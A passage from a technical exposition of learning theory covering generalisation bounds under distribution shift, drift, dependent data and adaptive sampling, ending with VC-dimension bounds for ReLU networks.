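More data shrinks Δ but not the discrepancy. The rule with an average error rate of 17% has an error rate of 30% at hospital C, so the discrepancy between P̄ and hospital C is at least 0.13. If it is exactly 0.13, the gap between training error and risk at C is at most 0.153 with 10,000 records and 1,000 rules. A million records, collected in the same proportions from each hospital, would lower this bound only to 0.132.

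Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, prove a version of this bound that uses the average of the discrepancies disc(P_i, Q) instead of disc(P̄, Q). By the triangle inequality, the average is never smaller, and it can be much larger. Suppose half the examples come from each of two hospitals, and every rule's risk is 0.1 higher than under Q at one and 0.1 lower at the other. The average discrepancy is then 0.1, but disc(P̄, Q) is 0 because the two differences cancel.

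Earlier work measured the difference between distributions by total variation distance or by the L1 distance, which is twice as large. For losses between 0 and 1, the discrepancy is at most the total variation distance, because it is a supremum over only the functions in F. Mohri and Muñoz Medina give an example with two long, partly overlapping rectangles that differ only in the second coordinate. As the rectangles get longer, the L1 distance between the uniform distributions on them approaches its maximum of 2. The discrepancy for thresholds on the first coordinate is still zero, because that coordinate has the same distribution on both rectangles. Similarly, if creatinine and outcomes have the same joint distribution at every hospital, the discrepancy for creatinine thresholds is zero even between a hospital with much older patients and the others.

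### When samples reveal the discrepancy

If we also have labelled examples from Q, with uniform deviation Δ_Q, the largest difference between the two empirical risks is within Δ + Δ_Q of the true discrepancy, again by the triangle inequality. For yes-or-no rules, if the class contains the opposite of each of its rules, we can compute this difference by flipping the outcomes in one sample and finding the rule with the smallest sum of error rates on the two samples.

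But a labelled sample from Q also bounds the risk directly, since Qf is at most the empirical risk on that sample plus Δ_Q. A bound that uses the estimated discrepancy is never smaller than this direct bound. The estimate is more useful for deciding how much of the older data to include in training.

Often only the inputs from Q are available. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced a discrepancy for this case. It compares predictors with one another instead of with outcomes:

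sup over h, h′ in H of |E_Q L(h(x), h′(x)) − E_P̄ L(h(x), h′(x))|,

where L is the loss. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains, the name comes from discrepancy problems in combinatorics. If the losses between pairs of predictors have finite pseudo-dimension, n unlabelled inputs from each distribution determine this quantity to within order 1/√n.

The unlabelled discrepancy bounds the labelled discrepancy if a single function in H gives the correct outcome under both distributions. Without such a condition, the unlabelled discrepancy can be 0 even when a rule that is perfect under one distribution is always wrong under the other. This happens, for example, when two hospitals have identical patients but use opposite outcome codes.

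### What an average conceals

Even when Q is one of the sources in the sample, a small average risk may say little about it. If source j supplies a share p_j of the examples and has distribution Q_j, then P̄f is at least p_j Q_j f, and so

Q_j f ≤ P̄f / p_j.

If a source supplies 1% of the examples, an error rate of 1 on that source adds only 0.01 to a rule's average risk. A rule with an average risk of 0.05 can therefore be wrong on every patient from a hospital that supplied at most 5% of the records.

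A very small average risk gives a more informative bound on the risk at each source. In the earlier example, a rule with no mistakes on 10,000 records had average risk below 0.001, so its risk at a hospital with a 1% share is below 0.1. When the average risk is larger, one can apply the deviation bound to each source separately. For 1,000 rules and the 100 records of that small hospital, the bound is about 0.23, ten times its value for the pooled sample.

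### Learning for every source

Given k distributions Q_1,…,Q_k, called sources, multi-distribution learning seeks a predictor whose largest risk over the sources is within ε of the smallest value that any function in the class achieves. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) describes a sampling model in which the learner repeatedly chooses a source, possibly based on everything seen so far, and receives an independent example from it. The sample complexity is the total number of examples drawn from all sources.

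With data collected in advance from k sources, a class of VC dimension d requires order dk/ε² examples in the worst case, about as many as learning each source separately. Choosing sources on demand can require far fewer. Learning a rule from a mixture of sources takes order d/ε² examples, and checking a fixed rule on every source takes about k/ε². If the learner can alternate between these tasks without many repetitions, the total is about (d + k)/ε². For d = 10, k = 20 and ε = 0.05, dk/ε² is 80,000 and (d + k)/ε² is 12,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

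Most algorithms for the general case treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a rule, and an opponent chooses a source on which the rule does badly. Over many rounds, the opponent shifts weight towards the sources on which the learner does badly, and the learner adapts. The final predictor picks one of the learner's rules at random for each new input.

Awasthi and colleagues posed the open problem of whether order (d + k)/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithms. Within months, *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gave a bound within a factor of this that grows more slowly than any power of k/ε, and *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) showed that this many examples are enough, up to logarithms.

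Because earlier examples determine which source comes next, the whole sample is no longer independent. If the learner collects data in rounds and fixes the sources at the start of each round, our theorem still applies to any single round, conditional on the earlier rounds. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) treats the number of rounds, like the number of examples, as a quantity to keep small.

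Sampling every source equally can also work well on a fixed problem. *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning* (Hanashiro and Jaillet, 2023) studies a finite set of rules with n examples from each source. If a rule's worst-source risk exceeds the best possible by a gap g, the chance of choosing it eventually falls roughly like exp(−ng²/2). The worst-case rate is slower because it also covers problems whose gaps shrink as the sample grows.

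When one rule makes no errors on any source, on the order of (d + k)/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) asked whether this faster rate still holds under moderate label noise. In their setting, all sources share a best rule, and each label disagrees with it with probability at most η < 1/2. The learner may return a different rule for each source.

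The algorithm trains a rule on an even mixture of the sources on which no rule has yet done well. If the rule's average excess risk on this mixture is at most ε, its excess risk can be 2ε or more on at most half of these sources. The algorithm then tests the rule on each source, sets aside those where the rule does well, and repeats the process with the rest.

The tests turn out to be expensive. Telling an error rate of 0.25 from one of 0.25 + ε takes about 1/ε² examples, unless one first learns the best rule for that source. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that, with noise rate 1/4, every method needs at least order

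d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

examples. For a single source, order d/ε is enough up to logarithms. With d = 10, k = 20 and ε = 0.05, the second term is 4,000, the same as the cost of learning the 20 sources separately, so sharing data saves at most constants and logarithms.

### Weighted examples and the effective sample size

With a fixed data set, we can still change the mixture by weighting the examples. Choose non-negative weights w_1,…,w_n that sum to 1, without looking at the examples, and define

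R̂_w(f) = Σ w_i f(Z_i), P_w = Σ w_i P_i.

The expected value of R̂_w(f) is P_w f. Let Δ_w be the largest gap between the two over the class. The first proof of this section then gives

Qf ≤ R̂_w(f) + Δ_w + disc(P_w, Q).

Each step that bounds Δ_w depends on the weights through the sum of their squares. Changing the i-th example now changes Δ_w by at most w_i, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds the chance that Δ_w exceeds its mean by s or more by exp(−2s²/Σw_i²). The finite-maximum lemma depends, as before, on the squared length of the weighted vectors, and its bound becomes √(2 ln N · Σw_i²). Both expressions equal the unweighted ones with n replaced by

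n_eff = 1 / Σ w_i².

This is the effective sample size, n_eff. It equals n when all the weights are equal, and m when m examples share all the weight equally. The packing bound already allows weights, so the chaining argument still applies and Δ_w is of order √(d/n_eff).

The earlier weights for the three hospitals reduce the effective sample size from 10,000 to 8,710. The reduction is far greater when one source supplies very few of the records. If one hospital supplies 99% of 10,000 records and another 1%, giving the two hospitals equal weight reduces the effective sample size to 396.

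### Old data and new data

Suppose hospital D has 1,000 records of its own, drawn from Q, and can add 10,000 older records from elsewhere. The discrepancy between the older source and Q is D = 0.05. Give the old records a total weight of α, divided evenly, and the new ones 1 − α. Then disc(P_w, Q) = αD, and for 1,000 rules and 95% confidence,

Δ_w + disc(P_w, Q) ≤ 2.30 √(α²/10,000 + (1 − α)²/1,000) + 0.05α.

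| Training data | Weight α on old records | Effective sample size | Deviation | Discrepancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New records only | 0 | 1,000 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.073 |
| Old records only | 1 | 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| All records weighted equally | 0.91 | 11,000 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Best weights | 0.66 | 6,280 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.062 |

With the best weights, a new record counts about five times as much as an old one. The derivative at α = 0 shows that including old records lowers the bound exactly when D is smaller than the deviation bound for the new records alone, which is 0.073 here. The number of old records does not affect this condition, only the size of the reduction. Even with unlimited old records, the total cannot fall below 0.05.

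The calculation requires knowing D, or a bound on it, before choosing the weights. Trying many weightings and keeping the one with the best result would require a bound that holds for all of them at once.

### Gradual drift

Now let the examples arrive in order while the distribution changes slowly. The target Q is the next distribution, P_{n+1}. Suppose that the discrepancy between consecutive distributions is at most ρ. (The literature usually calls this rate Δ, which already denotes the uniform deviation here.)

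We train on the last m examples only. By the triangle inequality, the distribution from s steps ago has discrepancy at most sρ from Q, and averaging over s = 1,…,m gives (m + 1)ρ/2. If the uniform deviation is at most C√(d/m) at the chosen confidence level, empirical risk minimisation on the window satisfies

Qf̂ − Qf_Q ≤ 2C√(d/m) + (m + 1)ρ.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

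m = C^(2/3) (d/ρ²)^(1/3),

and at this window the first term is 2mρ, twice as large as mρ. The excess risk is therefore at most

3C^(2/3) (dρ)^(1/3) + ρ,

up to rounding m to a whole number. Mohri and Muñoz Medina obtain a bound of this form. The bound doesn't depend on n, provided that n is at least m, so a longer history does not help.

For 1,000 rules, 2C√d becomes 4.6. If the discrepancy grows by at most one millionth per record, the best window is about 17,400 records and the excess risk is at most about 0.052. If the discrepancy grows eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the bound doubles.

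Exponential smoothing is an alternative to a sharp window. It multiplies an example's weight by a fixed factor q < 1 with each step into the past. On a long history, its effective sample size is (1 + q)/(1 − q) and the weighted average age of its examples is 1/(1 − q). A window with the same effective sample size has the same average age, so the two methods give the same bound. The weights that minimise the bound fall linearly to zero with age, and they improve on a window by only about 4%.

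### Why the cube root is unavoidable

No method can improve on the order (dρ)^(1/3) in general. In one example, there are d equally likely types of patient, and the rules can label them in every possible way. At first, every patient returns with probability one half. During the last m steps, this probability moves away from one half by ρ per step, upwards for some types and downwards for others. Consecutive distributions during these steps differ by ρ in total variation distance, so their discrepancy is at most ρ.

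By the end of the drift, each probability is mρ from one half, and each type has appeared about m/d times during the drift. Detecting a bias of b takes about 1/b² coin tosses, so the directions remain hard to detect while (m/d)(mρ)² is below some constant. This allows m to be as large as order (d/ρ²)^(1/3). A learner that guesses many directions wrong then has excess risk of order mρ, which is (dρ)^(1/3).

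*Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) introduced the model in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels drifts. For noise-free labels, the upper bound on the error first falls like d/n and then settles at order d^(2/3)ρ^(1/2). *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) showed that an excess error of ε is achievable with noisy labels if the drift per step is at most order ε³/(d ln(1/ε)), and that drift of at most order ε³/d is necessary. *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1999) removed the logarithm, which gives the rate (dρ)^(1/3). Mohri and Muñoz Medina then replaced total variation distance with discrepancy, so the same rate holds even when the distributions change greatly in ways that do not affect the losses.

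Barve and Long found a better rate for a fixed target function without noise. Learning to error ε can then tolerate drift ρ of order ε²/(d ln(1/ε)), so the error is about √(dρ), up to a logarithm. The exponent comes from the calculation for a window of m examples. When some function makes no mistakes, the deviation term is of order d/m instead of √(d/m), and d/m + mρ is smallest at m = √(d/ρ), where it equals 2√(dρ).

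### When the drift rate is unknown

Choosing the window requires a value for ρ, which may be impossible to estimate from the data because there is only one example from each distribution. Mohri and Muñoz Medina suggest estimating discrepancies during periods when the distribution stays fixed, as the distribution of spam might within a day, but not every problem has such periods.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, showed how to choose a good window of recent examples without estimating the drift. Let S(r) be a bound on the uniform deviation for the last r examples that holds simultaneously for r = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The algorithm starts with r = 1 and compares each function's empirical risk on the last r examples with its empirical risk on the last 2r. If the two differ by at most 4S(r) for every function, it doubles r and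 repeats the comparison. Otherwise it stops and trains on the last r examples.

If the algorithm stops, the drift is large. The two empirical averages are within S(r) and S(2r) of their expected values, so the average distributions over the two windows have discrepancy above 2S(r). At least one of these average distributions is therefore more than S(r) from the current distribution, and so is at least one of the last 2r distributions.

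If the algorithm continues, the discrepancy between the two windows is at most about 5.7S(r). Doubling the window can add up to this much drift error, but it lowers the deviation bound by only about 0.29S(r). Mazzetto and Upfal therefore analyse an inflated bound, 21S(r) plus the drift error. Doubling lowers the 21S(r) term by about 6.2S(r), which is more than the drift error can add, so it never makes the inflated bound worse.

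The result is an excess risk within a constant factor of the smallest value, over all r, of

√(d/r) + (largest discrepancy between the current distribution and any of the last r),

apart from a term for the confidence level that contains ln ln r. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for any non-decreasing limits on the drift.

This guarantee can be much better than (dρ)^(1/3), even when the drift rate is exactly ρ. In one example, the labels are reversed on two short intervals in turn. The distribution changes by ρ at almost every step, but every past distribution is within ρ of the current one. The entire history is therefore useful, and the error is of order ρ + √(d/n). A method that relies only on the drift rate would keep about ρ^(−2/3) examples and guarantee an error of ρ^(1/3). For ρ = 0.001 and a long history, its guarantee would be 0.1 instead of about 0.001, ignoring constants.

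The constants are large. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 records without drift, 21S(r) is at least 0.48, while the ordinary deviation bound is 0.023. The algorithm must also find the largest difference between two empirical risks over the whole class, which is computationally hard for many classes.

### Later methods

The doubling argument relies on knowing how quickly S(r) falls, so it can't directly use a deviation bound computed from the data. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) solves this problem for estimating a discrete distribution. Its algorithm lists the windows at which the computed bound improves and compares each new window with all the earlier ones.

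Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replace the window with wavelets. They treat each rule's losses over time as a noisy signal, split the signal into differences between averages at several time scales, set the small differences to zero, and reconstruct the latest value. Minimising this estimate takes one optimisation over the class, compared with about ln n for Mazzetto and Upfal's method, but the wavelet method's excess-risk bound is larger by a factor of order ln n.

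Baby and colleagues tested the method on 192 months of apartment sales in Dubai, using it to choose among ten price models each month. When 1% of the data was used for validation, the simplest wavelets gave a mean squared error of 0.0722, compared with 0.0790 for an adaptive rolling window. When 5% was used, the rolling window did slightly better, with an error of 0.0719 compared with 0.0736. Wavelets therefore seem most useful when recent validation data are scarce.

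Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, compare the best predictor for the weighted past with the best predictor for the present, instead of using the discrepancy. For squared error and a linear model with p coefficients, the estimation error is of order p/n_eff, up to a logarithm, and the drift error is the squared distance between the two predictors. If the best predictor moves by at most κ per step, the two errors for a window of m examples add up to about p/m + κ²m². The minimum of this sum over m is of order (pκ)^(2/3). The exponent is twice the earlier one because excess squared error is a squared distance.

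Squaring also changes the best window size after a sudden change in distribution. Suppose the distribution changed a steps ago and we use a window of the last s > a examples. The share of outdated examples is 1 − a/s, and the drift error is proportional to the square of this share. As s increases just past a, the drift error grows more slowly than the estimation error falls, so the window that minimises the bound always includes some examples from before the change. In a discrepancy bound, the drift error is proportional to the share itself, so extending the window past the change helps only if the change was small enough.

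Brock and Nagler's guarantee holds for a class of weights at once, so it also covers weights chosen by testing them on past data. *Beyond Aggregate Drift* (2026) considers several clients that train together while their data drift at different rates. It uses separate validation data to select from a finite list of window combinations, each with one window per client.

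## What goes wrong when examples depend on one another?

The most extreme dependence occurs in the coin-toss example where McDiarmid's inequality failed. All n examples are copies of one fair draw, so increasing n does not bring the empirical risk any closer to the true risk.

Weak dependence can do nearly as much damage if it is spread over the whole sample. Suppose that a function's losses all have variance σ² and that every pair of them has correlation ρ. The variance of the empirical risk is then

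σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

An outbreak affecting every hospital might produce a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between each pair of records. The average of 10,000 such records would then have the same variance as the average of about 99 independent records. However many records the hospitals add, the equivalent number stays below 100.

### Where the proof uses independence

The identity E[R̂(f)] = P̄f survives, because it needs only linearity. Two other steps fail.

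One step that fails is exchanging each example with its ghost separately. If the ghost sample is a copy of the whole sequence, with the same internal dependence, we can exchange the two samples only as wholes. That justifies only one random sign for the entire sum, which produces no cancellation between terms. If the ghosts are independent of one another, exchanging one pair puts an unrelated example into the real sample. For example, two copies of a coin toss are always (0, 0) or (1, 1), but after one exchange they can be (0, 1).

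The other is concentration, because McDiarmid's proof needs later examples whose distributions do not depend on Z_i.

### Independent ghosts and a concentration assumption

Fabien Lauer's *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* uses a ghost sample of mutually independent copies Z_i', each drawn from the distribution of the corresponding Z_i. In the tail form of symmetrisation, the step that introduces the ghost sample then holds for any dependence between the real examples, because its proof applies Chebyshev's inequality only to the mean over the ghost sample.

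Lauer then states a theorem for yes-or-no predictors of VC dimension d, with no condition on the dependence. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class is supposed to satisfy

P̄f ≤ R̂(f) + 2√(2(d ln(2en/d) + ln(2/δ)) / n).

The theorem is false as stated. For d = 1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.037. But if the class contains a function whose losses are all copies of one coin toss, that function's average risk exceeds its empirical risk by 0.5 in half of all samples.

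The proof wrongly gives each difference f(Z_i') − f(Z_i) a separate random sign because each difference is symmetric on its own. This step requires the joint distribution of all the differences to stay the same when any subset of them changes sign. In the coin example, if the real losses are all 0, no difference is negative. With 10,000 examples, the two sample means then differ by about 0.5, but after inserting random signs the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.007. Lauer's Rademacher version also fails, because it applies McDiarmid's inequality to arbitrarily dependent examples.

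To repair the argument, we need an assumption that limits the dependence. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*, use one from statistical physics. The influence of Z_j on Z_i is the largest change, in total variation distance, that altering Z_j alone can cause in the distribution of Z_i given all the other examples. The Dobrushin coefficient α is the largest total influence that any one example receives. If α < 1, and if changing the i-th example changes g by at most c_i, then

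P(|g − E[g]| ≥ s) ≤ 2 exp(−(1 − α)s² / (2 Σ c_i²)).

The examples may have different distributions. Suppose patients lie in a row of beds, and each record depends directly only on its two neighbours, with an influence of at most 0.25 from each. Then α is at most 0.5. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 records, the union bound gives a deviation of 0.065 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.023 for independent records. Part of the increase comes from a weaker constant, since the formula gives 0.046 even at α = 0. Dagan and colleagues note that when α is only slightly above the limit of 1, the examples can be extremely dependent.

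For infinite classes, we can use brackets, which require only that the averages of their endpoints concentrate. With the 1,000 brackets used earlier for creatinine thresholds, the bound is about 0.068, compared with 0.024 under independence. *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data*, an annotated bibliography, lists a proof that all classes of finite VC dimension have finite bracketing numbers. Subject to measurability conditions, this gives a uniform law for any stationary sequence in which the average of each fixed function converges to its expected value. The proof gives no general rate of convergence, because the number of brackets depends on the distribution.

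To get a uniform bound of order √(d/n), Dagan and colleagues assume that every example has the same distribution and that the "log-coefficient", a measure of dependence, is at most 1, which is stricter than Dobrushin's condition. Under Dobrushin's condition alone, they prove that some algorithm learns from about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is weaker than a uniform bound.

### Cutting a sequence into blocks

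In a time series, nearby examples may be strongly dependent while distant ones are almost independent. The mixing coefficient β(*a*) measures the remaining dependence across a gap of *a* steps. It is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the examples before and after the gap and the distribution they would have if the two groups were independent.

We cut the sequence into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a, so that n = 2aμ, and keep every second block. Replacing these μ blocks with independent blocks that have the same individual distributions changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a). Each block counts as one example, and the loss of f on a block is its average loss over the examples in that block. The earlier theory allows different distributions, so it applies directly to the independent blocks, with ghost blocks in place of ghost examples. Averaging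 within blocks cannot increase the distance d_1, so Haussler's packing bound still applies.

Treating the remaining blocks in the same way gives, for a class of m functions,

P(Δ ≥ ε) ≤ 4m exp(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1)β(a).

Suppose n = 100,000, m = 1,000 and β(a) = 2^(−a/5), so the dependence halves every five steps. With blocks of length 100, μ = 500 and the mixing term is about 0.001. At 95% confidence the deviation is at most 0.106, compared with 0.007 for independent examples. Blocks of length 50 would double μ, but the mixing term would rise to almost 2, making the bound useless. For a class of pseudo-dimension 10, blocks of length 100 give a deviation bound of about 0.59, compared with 0.048 for independent examples.

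The mixing term also limits the confidence level. Lauer quotes a general version of the bound by Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh, which requires δ > 4(μ − 1)β(a), and notes that some engineering applications need δ near one in a billion. In addition, β(a) is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

Some sequences do not mix even though the influence of their starting point fades. For example, suppose each value is half the previous value plus either 0 or 1/2, chosen by a fair coin toss. The influence of the starting point halves at every step, but the binary digits of the current value record every earlier toss, so a later value determines the earlier ones exactly and β(a) never falls. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) proves uniform convergence for sequences of this kind, in terms of Rademacher complexity, when each step contracts distances and the functions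 in the class are sufficiently regular.

Other work reduces the loss of sample size. For certain regular classes, *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (Maurer, 2023) gives a uniform bound in which the mixing time adds to the required sample size instead of multiplying it. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* shows that, for squared error and under a condition on the tails of the functions in the class, the mixing time does not multiply the leading term of the empirical risk minimiser's error.

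### Examples chosen in response to earlier ones

A clinical trial may decide whom to enrol next after seeing earlier outcomes. The distribution of Z_i then depends on Z_1,…,Z_{i−1}, possibly in a way designed to mislead the learner. Here the natural reference is the conditional average risk,

(1/n) Σ E[f(Z_i) | Z_1,…,Z_{i−1}].

The conditional average risk can differ greatly from P̄f. If the n examples are all copies of one coin toss, every example after the first is predictable, so the empirical risk is within 1/(2n) of the conditional average risk.

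Symmetrisation draws each ghost Z_i' from the conditional distribution of Z_i given the real past. Exchanging the last example with its ghost leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but exchanging an earlier pair changes the past on which all later distributions depend. The proof therefore starts with the last pair, inserts a random sign, replaces the pair with the worst possible one, and then repeats these steps for each earlier pair in turn. The worst pair at each step can depend on the signs before it.

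The examples therefore form a binary tree, in which each sign determines whether the next example comes from the left or the right branch. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, define the sequential Rademacher complexity as

Rad_seq(F) = sup_z E sup_f (1/n) Σ σ_i f(z_i(σ_1,…,σ_{i−1})),

where the outer supremum is over all trees z of depth n. For any distribution of the sequence, the expected largest excess of conditional average risk over empirical risk is at most 2 Rad_seq(F). If all nodes at the same depth carry the same example, the expression inside the outer supremum is the ordinary complexity on a fixed list.

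Dependence barely weakens the bound for finite classes, because the complexity of a class of m functions is still at most √(2 ln m / n). Covering numbers and chaining also have versions for trees. Contraction weakens more. For a loss with Lipschitz constant L, the inequality that Rakhlin and colleagues prove has the factor 8L(1 + 4√2 (ln(en²))^(3/2)), which is about 3,900L for n = 10,000.

**The halving argument.** For infinite classes, the change can be decisive. We return to the creatinine thresholds, with levels measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The first patient has level 1/2, and a fair coin decides whether that patient returns. If the patient returns, the thresholds below 1/2 were right, and we keep those. Otherwise, we keep the rest. The next patient's level is the midpoint of the remaining interval, and we repeat the process with a new coin toss each time.

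After n patients, an interval of length 2^(−n) remains, and any threshold inside it fits all n outcomes. But every outcome was a fair coin toss, so every rule has average risk and conditional average risk 1/2. The uniform deviation is therefore 1/2 for every n, although the class has VC dimension 1.

Concentration for each rule does not help, even though the losses of any fixed threshold are independent fair coin tosses and Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. Brackets fail because the share of patients whose levels lie between two fixed thresholds does not converge to its expected value. The levels converge to a random point, so nearly all of them fall in the interval that contains it.

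The tree in this example has 1/2 at its root, 1/4 and 3/4 below it, and so on. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the largest tree on which the class can produce the labels along every path, so it is infinite for thresholds. For yes-or-no classes, the sequential uniform law holds exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that the sequential complexity is then at most of order √(d/n), where d is now the Littlestone dimension.

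The same paper also covers random sampling from a stream whose source reacts to the sampling, as traffic reacts to a navigation app that measures it. A random subset of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² items is enough to estimate every frequency in the class to within ε, however long the stream. But with thresholds, the source can defeat such a sampler by halving. It sends the midpoint of the current interval each time, then moves to the upper half if the sampler keeps the item and to the lower half if not, so all the kept items lie below all the rejected ones.

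The attack needs unlimited precision. If a laboratory reports only 1,000 different creatinine levels, the halving can continue for only nine patients. Rakhlin and colleagues show that replacing the jump at θ with a ramp of fixed slope also restores the uniform law.

Choosing adaptively among a few fixed sources is much less harmful. We can treat each of k hospitals as having drawn its records in advance and listed them in order. The sample then consists of the first few records from each list, whatever the selection strategy, so a bound that holds for every list and every length covers all strategies. For a class of VC dimension d, the resulting bound on the deviation from the conditional average risk is of order √(k(d + ln(kn/δ))/n).

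*Online Learning* (2011) defines a complexity for such intermediate cases that depends on the distribution of the sequence. It equals the ordinary Rademacher complexity for i.i.d. data and never exceeds the worst-case sequential complexity. *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* extends the sequential theory to functions of k examples, where a separate adversary chooses each example.

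### Cycles that start afresh

Some dependent processes restart from time to time. When a queue empties, for instance, what happens next does not depend on how it emptied. Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, use such restarts to avoid mixing coefficients. They allow arbitrary dependence within the cycles between restarts, but assume that the cycles are i.i.d. with finite mean length and that the learner observes where each one begins and ends.

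The target R is the long-run average loss, which equals the expected total loss in a cycle divided by the expected cycle length. The estimate R̂_c is the average loss over completed cycles. Fix a cut-off u for the cycle length. For a fixed function with losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R − R̂_c| ≤ [3√(H ln(J/δ)) + 2u(ln(J/δ) + 1) + T + Mβ_c(u)] / D.

Here D is the total length of the completed cycles and M is their number plus one. H is the sum of the squared lengths of the completed cycles no longer than u, and T is the total length of the longer ones. J is a number of order ln(n/u) that the user can calculate. The only unknown is β_c(u), the expected length of a cycle when cycles no longer than u are counted as 0.

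If no cycle can exceed 20 steps, setting u = 20 makes both T and β_c(u) zero. Suppose 100,000 observations form 10,000 cycles with a mean squared length of 125. The bound is then about 0.087 at 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.0136 for 10,000 independent examples. The bound is loose partly because it uses the cycle lengths but not the variance of the losses.

Long cycles have a disproportionate effect on the error bound. In one example, a customer arrives in each time slot with probability p and needs two slots of service. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.45 increases the average cycle length from 1.5 to 5.5 slots. The leading term of the bound on the expected error grows by a factor of about 5.5, while the square root of the average cycle length less than doubles.

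If the probability of a long cycle falls exponentially with its length, a suitable cut-off makes the unknown term of order (ln n)/n, which is negligible compared with 1/√n. If the probability falls only like length^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, the unknown term can be as large as the rest. When the cycle lengths have a moment of order above two that is suitably bounded relative to their mean ℓ, the best possible error is of order √(ℓ/n), so the sample is about as informative as n/ℓ independent examples.

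Banerjee and Alquier use a PAC-Bayes argument to extend the bound to many predictors. The extended bound applies to a predictor drawn at random from a distribution G, which may depend on the data. Its complexity term is the relative entropy KL(G‖G_0), which measures how far G is from a distribution G_0 fixed in advance. Since β_c(u) does not depend on the predictor, one can choose G by minimising the observable part of the bound.

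### Dependent examples with different distributions

Tang and Liu (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification*, allow dependence and unequal distributions together, without requiring restarts. For each pair i < j, they take the largest total variation change in the distribution of the examples from j onwards that altering the i-th example can cause, with the earlier examples held fixed. Let g_i be 1 plus the sum of these influences over all j > i, and put V = Σ g_i²/n². For losses between 0 and 1, their general theorem implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

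E_G[P̄f] ≤ E_G[R̂(f)] + √((KL(G‖G_0) + ln(√(2n)/δ)) · nV / (2n − 1)).

Independent examples have V = 1/n. If the influence halves with each step, every g_i is below 2 and V is below 4/n, so the last term is at most twice its value under independence. For n copies of one draw, V is about n/3 and the bound is useless, as it should be with only one independent example. If G puts all its weight on one of 1,000 rules that G_0 weights equally, the relative entropy is ln 1,000. With 10,000 records, the last term is 0.027 under independence and at most 0.055 when the influence halves with each step.

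Tang and Liu apply the theorem to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The bound has extra terms because the goal is to predict the label of a node that joins later. These terms account for the distance between the new node's distribution and those of the old nodes, the dependence of each node on later ones, and differences in how the new node connects to the graph. They also assume that the new node's connections are independent of all the nodes' features and labels, which is doubtful in a social network because people tend to connect with others like themselves.

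We can compute the training loss and the relative entropy from the data and the chosen distributions, but not the influences and the drift terms, which depend on the unknown distribution of the whole graph. A numerical guarantee therefore requires outside knowledge of how strongly the nodes depend on one another and how fast the graph changes.

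## Do these bounds explain how well trained neural networks predict?

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and still predict well on new data. For such networks, a bound that depends only on the size of the class of predictors gives no information. Bounds that use narrower classes or weight predictors unequally explain part of why these networks predict well. A held-out test set gives a tight guarantee but doesn't explain why training worked.

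### Counting weights

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, s) for a sum s and makes the whole network piecewise linear. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers lies between

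c · WL ln(W/L) and C · WL ln W

for some constants c and C. The same limits hold for the pseudo-dimension.

The construction behind the lower bound stores labels in the binary digits of a weight, as the earlier one-parameter rule with infinite dimension does. But a ReLU network needs extra layers to extract more digits, so its depth limits how many labels a weight can store. One construction with 13,202 weights shatters a million points by storing 100 labels in each of 10,000 weights and reading them with 503 layers.

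If the dimension d is at least n, the bound in the numerical theorem is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. For every ε up to 1, ln K(ε) is at least d ln(2e) ≈ 1.69d, so the finite-maximum term alone exceeds 3.6.

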